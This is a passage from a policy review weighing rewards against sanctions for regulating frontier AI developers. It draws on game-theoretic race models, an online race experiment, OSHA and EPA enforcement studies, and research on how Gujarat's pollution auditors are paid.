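When a reward slows the giver by as much as it speeds up the recipient (x = y), the threshold is 78%, the same as with no incentive. Two developers who reward each other each lose one unit of speed and gain one, so their speeds don't change, and the unsafe developer is unaffected. To lower the threshold to 60%, a reward that slows the giver by 1 would have to speed up the recipient by 1.8.

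In the public goods experiments, rewards at a leverage of one also mostly failed, but punishment had mixed results. In the race, punishment can help even when the punisher loses more than the violator, because it slows the violator, who then waits longer for the prize.

Rewards beat punishments only in the part of the dilemma zone where rewards have a high cost and a much larger effect. The paper's example has a risk of 75%, a cost of 1.5 and an effect of 3. Rewarders replace unsafe developers, and then safe developers who accept rewards but never give any quickly replace the rewarders. Rewarders are therefore rare at any given moment, although they start the change. When the population includes both punishers and rewarders, the punishers displace the rewarders and the result is much like that of punishment alone.

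Punishment doesn't prevent unsafe development permanently, however. Once all violations stop, punishers earn the same as other safe developers, so their numbers can fall by chance until unsafe developers return. A permanent agency would be less likely to disappear this way, though a legislature can cut its budget after a few quiet years.

The closest thing to a fine in the model is a variant in which unsafe developers have some chance of being detected each round and, if detected, lose that round's earnings. This makes no real difference to the results, which isn't surprising because a round brings in at most 4 and the prize is 10,000. In the basic condition p × F ≥ G, the gain G is the prize, and a fine F tied to current income is tiny by comparison. If real developers resemble those in the model, an order that delays a model's release should deter them more than a moderate fine.

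### When punishment goes too far

At low risk, punishment can cause the over-regulation that the model of private regulators also produced. This happens when punishment leaves the punisher faster than the violator, which requires y − x to exceed s − 1. If a punisher moving at speed 1 gives up 0.3 to take 1 from a violator moving at 1.5, they end up at 0.7 and 0.5, and the punisher wins the prize. Punishers can then spread even where the developers as a group would gain from taking risks. At a disaster risk of 10%, when two developers switch from unsafe to safe, each one's payoff falls from 69.3 to 51.

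Rewards do not cause this damage in the model. If rewarders become more common when the risk is low, safe developers who don't give rewards replace them, and unsafe developers then replace those safe developers. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when a technology's risk is unknown, and that sanctions may be more effective once the risk is known to be high.

That advice depends heavily on who bears the cost of a disaster. In the model only the unsafe developer does, and the paper defends this by describing AI risk as directed more at individual developers or users than at everyone. This seems wrong for the dangers that worry governments most. It was already wrong for the Hugging Face break-in, where the victim was another company. Suppose that outsiders lose k times as much in a disaster as the developer does. Safety is then better for everyone together if

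d > (1 − 1/s)/(1 + k).

With s at 1.5 and k at 9, the threshold falls from 33% to 3.3%. For any risk between those two figures, regulation that is excessive under the model would be good policy. The paper's warning still holds for technologies whose failures mostly hurt their makers.

Another way around the problem is to punish only developers that break a promise to be safe. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) let the two developers agree to play safe before the race begins. The agreement stands only if both accept it. A developer that signs and then plays unsafe faces a sanction, either from its rival or from an outside institution such as the European Union. A developer that refuses to sign can take risks without being sanctioned.

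The table of earnings shows how the agreement could attract developers when risk is high and not when it is low, without anyone measuring the risk. In the main version of the model, a developer that is willing to sign plays unsafe if its rival refuses. At a risk of 60%, a developer that refuses meets only unsafe rivals and earns 30.8, while two signatories earn 51 each, less the small cost of signing. At 10%, refusing earns 69.3 and signing 51, so developers stay out. The sanction only has to deter developers from signing and then playing unsafe against a safe partner, which would otherwise earn them 61.0 at a risk of 60%. This can't be the whole explanation, since the paper reports similar safety in a variant where developers willing to sign play safe even without an agreement.

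According to Han and colleagues, commitments improve safety in the dilemma zone more than punishment alone does, and they avoid over-regulation when risk is low. But this result depends on someone noticing and punishing broken promises, which the White House accord does not provide for. The model also again leaves out the effects on outsiders. Two developers who both prefer to take risks can decline to sign, however their race might affect everyone else.

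### An institution with a budget

In other models an institution hands out the rewards and punishments, which is closer to what a regulator does. *First carrot, then stick* (Chen, Sasaki and colleagues, 2015) fully analyzes the switching policy that co-author Dieckmann has proposed. Players in a public goods game form random groups, and the institution has a fixed budget for each group. It can divide the budget among the cooperators as rewards, use it to punish the defectors, or do some of both.

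The best policy is to switch abruptly from rewards to punishments as cooperation spreads. In a group of ten, with a budget of 10 and a leverage of one for both tools, the institution can give two cooperators a reward of 5 each or take 1.25 from each of the eight defectors. If eight players cooperate, it can give each of them only 1.25 or take 5 from each of the two defectors. The budget affects each recipient more when it is spent on the smaller group, so the institution should switch when half the players cooperate. If punishment has the higher leverage, the switch should come sooner. With a leverage of three for punishment and one for reward, it should come when 25% cooperate. The policy still cost less than either tool alone in simulations where players interacted only with their neighbours, and in others where the players or the institution made mistakes.

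For frontier AI, this would mean rewarding the first few developers who adopt a safeguard and penalising the last few who don't. With six developers, the institution would switch from rewards to penalties once three comply, if both have equal leverage. But it has to know how many comply, and with so few developers, misjudging one could lead it to choose the wrong tool. The model also doesn't include a race, where a developer who expects to win a large prize by defecting might ignore any incentive the budget could cover.

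Chen and his co-authors noticed the conflict with experiments like the one in Erfurt, but left open whether punishing when defection is widespread is a human error or a sensible response to something missing from their model. One possibility is that the model leaves out a real overseer's ability to punish only a few defectors, as the leaders in Erfurt could, instead of spreading a fixed budget over all of them.

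Both the race model and the switching policy rank incentives mainly by how much compliance they produce or what they cost the institution. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, rank them by social welfare, which they define as everyone's earnings minus what the institution spends. In their simplest game, a cooperator pays c to give another player b. The institution spends t on each cooperator, who receives L × t, where L is the leverage, or it spends t on each defector, who loses L × t. If m of N players cooperate, welfare with rewards is

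m × (b − c + (L − 1) × t),

and with punishments it is

m × (b − c) − (N − m) × (1 + L) × t.

A reward wastes only the money that doesn't reach the recipient, while a punishment uses up the institution's money and destroys some of the defector's as well. With 100 players, a benefit of 2, a cost of 1, a leverage of 0.8 and spending of 1 per target, welfare is 48 with rewards and −12 with punishments if 60 players cooperate. If all 100 cooperate, welfare is 80 with rewards and 100 with punishments, because there is nobody to punish.

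These formulas also show why the cheapest way to secure compliance may not be the best for welfare. Cooperation is worthwhile only if L × t covers the cooperator's cost of 1. With a leverage of 0.5, the institution must spend about 2 on each cooperator. Half of that is lost, and this loss of 1 cancels the entire net benefit of cooperating, so even the cheapest reward that gets everyone to comply leaves society no better off than if nobody had complied. With a leverage of 1.5, a reward of about 0.67 is enough, and an official who wants compliance at the lowest cost would stop there. But each further unit spent adds half a unit to welfare, so by the welfare measure she should spend more.

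The paper's comparison strongly favoured rewards over punishments. In a population of 100, rewards produced more welfare than punishments of equal leverage whenever that leverage was above about 0.09. The best level of punishment was often zero, and the researchers had to make the benefit of cooperation 25 times its cost to find a case where it wasn't.

The paper probably overstates the case against sanctions. It adds up welfare over the mixed states that a population passes through until everyone cooperates or everyone defects, but leaves out the time after that, when a threat costs nothing and rewards still have to be paid. It also gives a higher score to incentives that prolong the transition, which a regulator would have little reason to want. Like the public goods games, it treats a fine as money destroyed. These choices affect the ranking of rewards and sanctions, but not the distinction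 between achieving compliance cheaply and making good policy.

### People playing the race

These models all assume that people copy whatever earns more. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people actually play. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies in a technology race. A safe choice moved a company one step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Each round used the race model's payoffs. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last, and whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. Participants could see each other's past choices and positions.

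Only a winner could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, someone who won after playing unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

The researchers' two main preregistered predictions were that people would play safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk, measured by a separate gambling task, would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants played unsafe 55.8% of the time at a maximum risk of 60% and 56.4% at 90%.

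The way the penalty was structured makes the null result less strange, though it doesn't explain why people played unsafe more than half the time. The penalty rose in proportion to the number of violations, while a lead of half a step was enough to win the prize, so the first violation was worth the risk in both groups. In a nine-round race at the 90% maximum, a player facing a safe rival can expect about 59 points for playing safe throughout, 99 for playing unsafe once, and 12 for always playing unsafe. The single unsafe move is enough to win the race and carries only a 10% risk of a setback. At the 60% maximum, it brings an expected 103 points.

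The group with a 10% maximum played unsafe 64.0% of the time, more often than either of the other groups, and both differences are statistically significant in a simple comparison. However, the researchers added this group only after seeing how people had behaved in the first two, and its make-up was different. South Africans made up 69% of it, compared with 23% of the group with a 60% maximum. In regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between the groups are no longer significant. People may respond when a small risk becomes a large one, but there is no evidence here that they respond when a large risk becomes larger.

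The findings in the paper's title and summary come from exploratory analyses of 2,888 choices by 338 participants. The researchers devised these analyses after their registered predictions had failed. In a regression that includes both players' last moves and their positions, the odds of an unsafe choice were more than twice as high if the rival had just played unsafe. Participants who began with an unsafe move were also somewhat more likely to play unsafe later.

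The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Being ahead was associated with fewer unsafe choices only when a person's last move and their rival's had both been safe. This association is barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). When the person's own last move had been unsafe, the association disappears or reverses.

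The influence of the rival's last move is also less certain than it first appears. Some pairs may make many unsafe moves throughout the game, in which case each player's unsafe moves will tend to follow the other's even if neither is reacting. The researchers' preregistered regression allows for differences between pairs. Its estimate of the effect of the rival's move is less than half as large as in the comparable exploratory regression, and just misses significance (p = 0.057). Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading these associations as causal.

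They suggest that policy should reduce competitive pressure and not rely only on individual risk. If people do copy a rival's unsafe moves, punishing one violation early could prevent several later ones, and showing each developer that the others are following the rules might also help. The experiment tested neither idea.

The result is also only indirect evidence about fines. The risk came from the technology, and a computer applied it without error. No authority had forbidden anything, so unsafe moves broke no rule and drew no disapproval, which seems to be part of why punishment works in public goods games. The setback also didn't affect anyone who lost the race, whereas a regulator could fine a careless loser too. Still, a company that thinks only about expected money would treat a probable loss much the same whether it came from an accident or a court. On that view, the result is weak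 evidence that raising an already heavy penalty may not change much.

### Rules that reach only part of the industry

In all these models the developers are alike, and each is responsible for its own safety. In practice, one company often builds a general-purpose AI model and another adapts it for hospitals or banks. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) studies what happens when the law sets a minimum level of safety only for the company that adapts the model.

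The general-purpose developer moves first and invests in performance and safety. The specialist then adds to both, and the two share the revenue. In the paper's basic example, they split revenue equally, each unit of safety brings in 1 unit of revenue, and investing an amount x costs x². Without regulation, each company invests 0.25 in safety, for a total of 0.5.

Now suppose that the law requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.4, which the industry already exceeds. The general-purpose developer can now invest nothing in safety, knowing that the specialist must supply the whole 0.4. Its profit from safety rises from 0.1875 to 0.2, while the specialist's falls from 0.1875 to 0.04, which is still better than leaving the market. Total safety drops by a fifth. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety.

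A requirement on both companies can do the opposite. If the general-purpose developer has to reach 0.5 and the finished product has to reach 1, each company invests 0.5 and earns 0.25 from safety. Safety doubles, and both companies are better off than without a rule. Each wanted to invest more if it could rely on the other to do the same, and the law makes that possible. A binding agreement does the same in the commitment model.

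Laufer and his co-authors prove that backfiring occurs across a broad class of such games, but never when the rule applies only to the general-purpose developer. They say these are possibilities in a model, not measurements of any real law. In their simulations, a narrow range of rules reduced safety, and only modestly, while a wider range helped both companies. The model assumes that any company that stays in the market obeys the rule, so it can't show whether rewards or sanctions secure compliance. It does show that a badly aimed rule can leave people less safe even when companies fully comply.

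### No one in the regulator's seat

None of these studies has a person acting as the regulator. Developers police each other in the race model, a formula sets the incentive in the institutional models, and a computer imposed the setbacks in the experiment. The leaders in Erfurt chose between rewards and punishments, and the experimenters measured the results, but the leaders' teammates were not racing anyone and had no safety measures to skip.

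A direct test would have some participants oversee AI developers, let them choose between rewarding safe conduct and sanctioning unsafe conduct, and measure how the developers then behaved. It would also need groups to which the experimenters assigned each tool at random. None of the studies described so far does this. The online race would be a natural place to start, with the addition of a third player who sees the developers' moves imperfectly and has a limited budget. Fernández Domingos and Han propose further experiments on monitoring, liability, commitments and coordinated slowdowns. These would help show which tools work in a race, but they would show what overseers prefer only if a participant chose the tool.

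## Inspections, fines and good-conduct programmes in workplace safety and pollution control

Officials who oversee factories have long chosen between rewards and sanctions, which nobody did in the studies of an AI race. In the United States, the main agencies are the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). OSHA enforces workplace safety rules in 29 states, and the other 21 run their own programmes. Both agencies can inspect and fine companies, and both have offered lighter supervision to companies with good records.

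Companies respond to OSHA's enforcement even though the fines they can expect are small. In 2016 OSHA and its state counterparts carried out 75,000 inspections, enough for less than 1% of the 8 million workplaces they cover, according to *Regulation by Shaming*, a draft paper by the economist Matthew Johnson (2017). Between 2009 and 2013 the average inspection led to about $4,600 in penalties. Together these figures imply an expected fine of roughly $43 a year for an average workplace. The expected fine is higher in dangerous industries, where inspectors spend more of their time, but a company that cared only about fines would often do better to ignore the rules.

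### What an inspection achieves

OSHA often inspects after an accident or a complaint, so its ordinary records don't reliably show what inspections achieve. Random selection avoids this problem, and from 1996 to 2006 California's state agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these randomly chosen workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

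Injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (interval 8.3% to 51.3%). The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced jobs or sales, and inspected firms were no more likely to go out of business. In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) added that the improvement seemed to last at least five years.

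Most earlier studies used the injury logs that OSHA makes employers keep, but inspectors often find gaps in these logs and order employers to fill them. An inspection can therefore make a workplace look more dangerous. Levine gives the example of very large manufacturing plants in the late 1980s, whose reported injury rates more than doubled after OSHA fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor records. He and his co-authors used workers' compensation claims instead of the logs, because inspections don't change anyone's reasons for filing claims.

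Levine presented the study to Congress as a randomised trial, which slightly overstates its design. The researchers did not know which other workplaces had been in the draw, so they had to pick comparison firms by industry, region and size. Inspectors also had some freedom to skip selected workplaces. The US Department of Labor reviewed the study and rated its causal evidence as "moderate" for these reasons.

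The same three researchers later studied a federal inspection lottery that did record which workplaces were in the draw. It covered 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010, in a programme for sites with injury rates two to four times the national average. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the foundation that supported the work, reports that workplaces selected for inspection had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work in the year of selection and the next three. The result narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.07). Only about 80% of the selected workplaces were inspected, so the reduction among those inspected was about 4%, or 0.8 injuries per workplace.

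The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reports a much larger effect of 9%, or 2.4 injuries per inspection over five years. Part of the gap is probably because 24% of the workplaces not selected in the draw were inspected within three years anyway, which makes the two groups more alike. But dividing 3% by the 56-point difference in inspection rates, a crude correction for this, gives only about 5%. The rest must come from other choices, such as the longer period. The researchers had committed to the 3% analysis in advance, so it deserves more weight than the 9%.

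Inspections look cheap even on the low estimate. An inspection under this programme cost OSHA about $3,400, so it spent roughly $4,250 for each serious injury avoided, not counting what employers spent on repairs and equipment.

These studies can't show how much of the effect comes from sanctions. Levine notes that after a visit, an employer might fix a violation, learn something from the inspector or pay more attention to safety. Johnson's draft cites a study by Shimshack and Ward (2005) that comes closer to isolating the effect of fines. Violations fell substantially across the whole state when an EPA inspection led to a fine, but inspections without a fine had no detectable effect. Shimshack and Ward think a fine changes what other companies expect the regulator to do.

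The effect of an inspection also depends on what the inspector checks. California requires employers to have a written plan for preventing injuries, and researchers at RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, found that the rule had only a small effect on safety. According to *What's so scary about I2P2?*, a report on the study in the trade magazine ISHN, inspectors often only read the plan. When they went further and found that an employer had failed to train workers, remove hazards or investigate injuries, injury rates fell by more than 20% over the next two years, but they cited such failures in only about 5% of inspections. Some of the fall in injuries may be a natural recovery after an unusually bad period, but the contrast with the rule's small overall effect is still large.

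### Choosing whom to inspect

More than doubling the number of inspections at highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat improved compliance only slightly. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports this result from an experiment with 960 plants, run with the state's pollution regulator. The experiment randomly assigned 481 plants to extra inspections and left 479 as a comparison group, according to a description of the same title by the research network J-PAL. Each plant in the first group had one guaranteed visit in the first quarter of the year and a two-in-three chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year on average.

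The regulator already had strong sanctions. It could close a plant, cut off its power and water, or force it to install equipment. Duflo and colleagues blame the way the experiment distributed the extra visits. When the regulator chose which plants to visit, it concentrated on those it suspected of polluting heavily. It visited half of all plants less than once a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest might get ten visits. The extra visits, which were assigned at random, found fewer extreme violators.

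The researchers then built a model of the regulator's decisions and used the experiment to estimate its main parameters. In their simulations, inspections the regulator assigned cut pollution about three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate depends on the model being right, so it is less certain than the finding that extra random visits did little to cut pollution.

The expected sanction can explain this result. An extra visit to a plant slightly over the limit makes detection more likely, but barely changes the chance of punishment if the regulator closes only the worst offenders. Random visits may have worked better in California partly because OSHA's inspectors are supposed to cite every violation they see, and partly because the Californian agency selected workplaces only from dangerous industries.

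Inspectors who can choose whom to visit can use that discretion to spare their friends. Using discretion well also depends on knowing roughly who the violators are. Duflo and colleagues found that the Gujarat regulator had poor information on pollution. A separate experiment in the state tackled this problem by changing how private auditors were paid.

OSHA could probably have targeted its inspections better too. Johnson, Levine and Toffel estimate that it could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a machine-learning model predicted that inspections would reduce injuries the most. Inspecting the workplaces where the model predicted the most injuries would have prevented nearly as many.

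Prediction of this kind works best for common harms. The Regulatory Review's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (2013), an essay on research at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that targeting firms with high injury rates sends inspectors to many that are fully compliant. It also misses firms that under-report injuries or have hazards that have not yet seriously hurt anyone. The researchers therefore planned to test other warning signs, such as financial trouble and violations of unrelated rules.

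### Naming violators in public

Publicity is an attractive sanction for an agency with little money because a press release costs almost nothing. In May 2009 OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices to issue one whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff of $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used this rule to measure how the press releases affected other companies.

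A workplace with a $41,000 penalty should be much like one with a $39,000 penalty, except that OSHA is more likely to publicise it. Johnson could therefore compare what happened afterwards at other workplaces in the same area and sector as each, whose managers were most likely to see the story in a local newspaper or trade journal. OSHA had not announced the cutoffs, so employers had no reason to negotiate their penalties down to just below them, and the penalties do not bunch there. He could measure later compliance using inspections that OSHA had planned in advance, since a press release might also change how often workers complain.

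In the 2017 draft, a press release reduced violations per inspection by 1.7, or 73%, at workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. Serious accidents at neighbouring workplaces also became less common. By comparison, earlier research had found that an inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 28% to 48%.

The best-known claim in the published version of *Regulation by Shaming* is that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. The estimate in the draft was "at least 40". The number depends heavily on how far the press release's effect is assumed to reach and how much an inspection is assumed to achieve. In slides with the same title, Johnson (2022) reports that other workplaces within 50 kilometres improved about 75% as much as if OSHA had inspected each of them.

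The 73% estimate also has limits. Only about 1% of inspections led to penalties above the cutoff, so the estimate applies to publicity about unusually bad violations. Regional offices also followed the rule loosely, and crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 25 to 30 percentage points, which makes the estimate less precise than it would be under a strict rule. It seems safer to conclude that publicity can have a large effect than to rely on a specific figure for how many inspections a press release can replace.

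The publicity led companies to improve safety in areas where labour unions were strong, but not noticeably where unions were weak, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). Johnson suggests that workers use the publicity to demand safer conditions or higher pay, and employers improve safety to avoid this. If he is right, OSHA's press releases work as a sanction because workers may act on them.

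### Rewards for a good record

The National Environmental Performance Track was the EPA's flagship reward programme. Plants that made several commitments to go beyond their legal duties received public recognition and modest regulatory relief, including a promise of fewer inspections.

*Performance Track's Postmortem* (Coglianese and Nash, 2014) concludes that nobody could show the programme's members to be top environmental performers. Members stood out most for how much they engaged with government and community groups. Coglianese and Nash also write in *Are Voluntary Environmental Programs the Answer?*, published in The Regulatory Review, that the programme "never achieved any demonstrable success".

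Some of the more damaging evidence came from within the EPA. *government sponsored greenwashing* (2008), a blog post that quotes a newspaper investigation, describes an audit by the agency's inspector general. Only two of the 30 members sampled had met all four goals they had set themselves. A separate internal analysis found "considerable non-compliance" among members, and enforcement records showed six with serious violations and 43 with other formal cases pending. These findings suggest that the EPA was rewarding some companies that hadn't earned it, though they don't show whether members broke the law more often than other plants did.

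Self-selection normally makes a programme like this look better than it is. Fewer inspections would add to this bias, since inspectors can't record violations at plants they don't visit. Performance Track did not show good results despite both biases, which makes the evidence against it stronger.

The evidence on OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs is harder to interpret. Through these programmes, OSHA recognises workplaces with good safety systems and promises them fewer inspections. Members have injury rates far below their industry's average, but Levine told Congress that this proves little, because a company needs a below-average rate to join and to stay in.

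Comparing members' injuries before and after they adopt the programme's methods doesn't solve the problem. Levine imagines that 100 companies with average injury rates adopt the methods in the hope of joining, and that the methods do nothing. Two years later some will have fewer injuries by luck, and only those can join, so the members will have low injury rates that have improved since they adopted the methods. A fair comparison would include the companies that tried and failed to qualify. Better still, OSHA could admit some qualified applicants by lottery and make the rest wait.

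Voluntary schemes without sanctions have done badly elsewhere too. Levine cites evaluations of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme and an environmental programme for ski resorts, neither of which found evidence of better environmental performance. He is more positive about the EPA's Audit Policy, which reduces penalties for companies that find and report their own violations. It improves compliance on average, though not in all circumstances. Unlike the OSHA programmes, it does not promise participants fewer inspections, so the agency can still check whether they deserve the reward.

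### Persuasion first, penalties later

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite made the classic case for graduated enforcement in their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They picture enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, where most cases should end, the regulator tries to persuade the company to comply. If that fails, the regulator moves up to warnings, then fines, then criminal charges, and finally to suspending or revoking the company's licence. When the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

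Their argument depends on companies having different motives. Some want to obey the law, and treating them as criminals from the start can turn them into opponents. Others will exploit a regulator who relies only on persuasion. Since the regulator often can't tell which kind it is facing, it begins by assuming goodwill and judges from the company's response whether that was right. The severe penalties at the top are supposed to make persuasion work at the bottom, even if the regulator seldom uses them. The regulator responds to each company separately, whereas in the switching policy of Chen and colleagues the institution changes tools according to how many players comply.

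Graduated enforcement can save a regulator money. Suppose 100 companies are breaking a rule, a conversation costs the regulator $1,000 and a prosecution costs $50,000. Prosecuting all of them costs $5 million. If 70 comply after a conversation, talking to all 100 first and then prosecuting the other 30 costs $1.6 million. But those 30 keep breaking the rule for some extra months, and fewer than 70 may comply if companies learn that the first refusal carries no penalty. So the case for graduated enforcement is weakest when a short delay is dangerous or when the regulator rarely prosecutes companies that refuse.

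A direct test would randomly assign some violators to persuasion first and others to immediate penalties. None of the experiments above did this. The lotteries in California and Gujarat determined only who got a visit, and the inspectors then followed their usual practice. Shimshack and Ward's finding that only inspections with fines deterred other companies fits the claim that persuasion needs a credible threat, but it doesn't show whether regulators should try persuasion before penalties.

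The broadest evidence comes from *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a review that combined 80 estimates from 58 studies on deterring corporate crime. It sorted the estimates into four groups: laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy (roughly, what agencies do to secure compliance, such as inspecting companies) and mixtures of these. Of the three single approaches, only regulatory policy significantly deterred offending by companies, and even that result varied with the type of study and how the reviewers measured effects.

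The reviewers recommend that agencies mix their interventions, and they link this advice to Braithwaite's responsive regulation. This is some support for using several tools, but it is a weak test of the pyramid, because an agency that fines and advises every company on the same day also uses a mixture. Braithwaite's *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016) praises the reviewers' diligence but sees limits in most of the tests available to them. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which grades research reviews, places low confidence in the review by Schell-Busey and colleagues. It places high confidence in *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), a related review by the same four researchers and two others.

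The European Commission starts with informal talks and then makes formal requests for information, which resembles the lower part of the pyramid. Whether this works as Ayres and Braithwaite intended depends on whether AI developers expect the Commission to move to tougher measures.

### What the agencies did with the evidence

The Gujarat regulator is the best example of an overseer who chose well. Its inspectors had poor information and no study to guide them, but according to the researchers' model, their way of choosing which plants to visit was much more effective than visiting plants at random. Officials who deal with the same few hundred plants for years may learn a lot about which ones are worth visiting.

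Choices between whole instruments look much less closely tied to results. OSHA expanded its press releases in 2009, years before anyone had measured their effect. After Donald Trump took office in January 2017, it stopped announcing enforcement cases against construction companies, according to the construction magazine ENR, but still publicised workshops and partnerships with industry. Johnson's draft dates from December 2017, so OSHA could not have been responding to it. In 2026, OSHA was again naming violators in its press releases, while also promoting OSHA Cares, an initiative that offers companies help with compliance.

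Workplace safety inspections have become less frequent even though the evidence for them has improved. OSHA carried out 23,531 between April and September 2025, down from 29,229 in the same months of 2024, according to ISHN's *Workplace safety news OSHA inspections drop* (2026). The figures come from Senator Elizabeth Warren, who, with five fellow Democrats, also complained of a 42% drop in fines for severe violations (Insurance Journal, 2026). They are opponents of the administration, and the lower count doesn't show whether OSHA dropped its least useful visits or its most useful ones. But cutting inspections would be a strange response to studies that found that each visit prevented injuries at a cost of a few thousand dollars.

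The EPA dropped Performance Track and increased inspections at about the same time, according to BusinessGreen's *EPA scraps Bush's Performance Track scheme*. These changes are consistent with the evidence, but the new administration may also have wanted to get rid of a programme it associated with George W. Bush. We can't tell whether the evidence or that association mattered more.

OSHA kept its Voluntary Protection Programs without knowing whether they worked. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the programs, and Levine cites the review in support of rigorous evaluation. In 2012 he testified at a House subcommittee hearing titled "Promoting Safe Workplaces through Voluntary Protection Programs".

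Coglianese and Nash write that the EPA launched dozens of voluntary programmes because Congress was deadlocked and the agency's own powers were limited. On this account, officials chose rewards because they could not get new rules. That choice may be sensible, but it is not evidence that they thought rewards worked better.

### From factories to frontier developers

The most obvious difference is that there are far fewer frontier AI developers than workplaces. A lottery with more than 13,000 workplaces was not quite enough to establish a 3% reduction in injuries. If an overseer of six frontier developers inspected three at random, the strongest possible result would be that all three then behaved more safely than the other three, and chance alone would produce that result one time in 20. An overseer of AI will have to rely more on close study of individual cases and on evidence from other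 fields.

Having few companies to oversee also makes inspection easier. OSHA can reach less than 1% of workplaces a year, but an AI regulator could inspect every frontier developer repeatedly. Choosing which company to visit would then matter less than choosing what to examine there. California's experience with written safety plans suggests that an inspector who only reads a developer's safety policy may miss whether anyone follows it.

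Workplace safety also has a measure of harm that doesn't depend much on the regulator or the employer's own records, which frontier AI lacks. Researchers disagree about how to tell whether a model is safe, and most reports of dangerous behaviour come from the developers themselves. If a regulator forced developers to look harder for incidents, reported incidents would probably rise, as injury rates did at the large manufacturing plants. The regulator might then seem to have failed, and a developer that looked less carefully would seem safer.

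Workplace injuries are common enough for past ones to help predict future ones. The harms that worry people most about frontier AI are rare or have never happened, so a developer with a clean record may have hazards that have not yet hurt anyone. Large harms also weaken the case for starting with persuasion. A factory that puts off fitting a guard rail during a few months of warnings endangers its own workers, but a developer that puts off fixing a dangerous model for as long could harm a great many people before the first fine.

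AI is also changing faster than enforcement studies can follow. Johnson tracked the effects of press releases for three years, and Levine followed inspected firms for five. A developer may replace its main model several times over either period, so a safeguard that inspectors secured for one model might be useless for the next.

Publicity might transfer to AI better than most of these tools, but it would work differently. Frontier developers already get national news coverage, so an official statement would matter mainly if it revealed a violation that outsiders did not know about. Their researchers are hard to replace and could pressure management even without a union. However, AI company staff would mostly be acting to protect other people, whereas workers who read about an unguarded machine worry about their own safety. Many AI company staff also own shares that would lose value if a release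 were delayed.

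## How certifiers and auditors are paid, and what that does to their reports

Companies usually choose and pay the auditors who check them. An auditor who reports a violation may lose the client, and one known for leniency may gain new clients. An overseer who relies on these reports has to get the auditor to tell the truth and the company to comply, and can use rewards or sanctions for both.

Credit ratings show signs of this conflict of interest. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Duflo and her colleagues tested a remedy in Gujarat, where they also ran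 the experiment with extra inspections.

### Audits that plants bought for themselves

Since 1996 Gujarat has required many of its most polluting plants to submit an annual audit. In the part of the scheme that the researchers studied, a plant hires a private audit firm, which visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollution and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The written safeguards look strict. The regulator recertifies audit teams every two years and can decertify teams that file inaccurate reports. No team may audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

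Audit prices suggested that many auditors were not doing the work. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees ($800), but plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees.

To check the auditors' reports, the researchers had technical staff from engineering colleges measure the same pollutants again. Auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, but 59% did in the repeat measurements. Auditors had also reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% in the repeat measurements. If that many plants had really been just under the limit, the repeat measurements would have been similar. Across all pollutants, about 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

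### A different way to pay them

The regulator approached researchers in 2009 for help with reforming the audits, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
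- A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough for proper measurements and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to check 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew the percentage but not which readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

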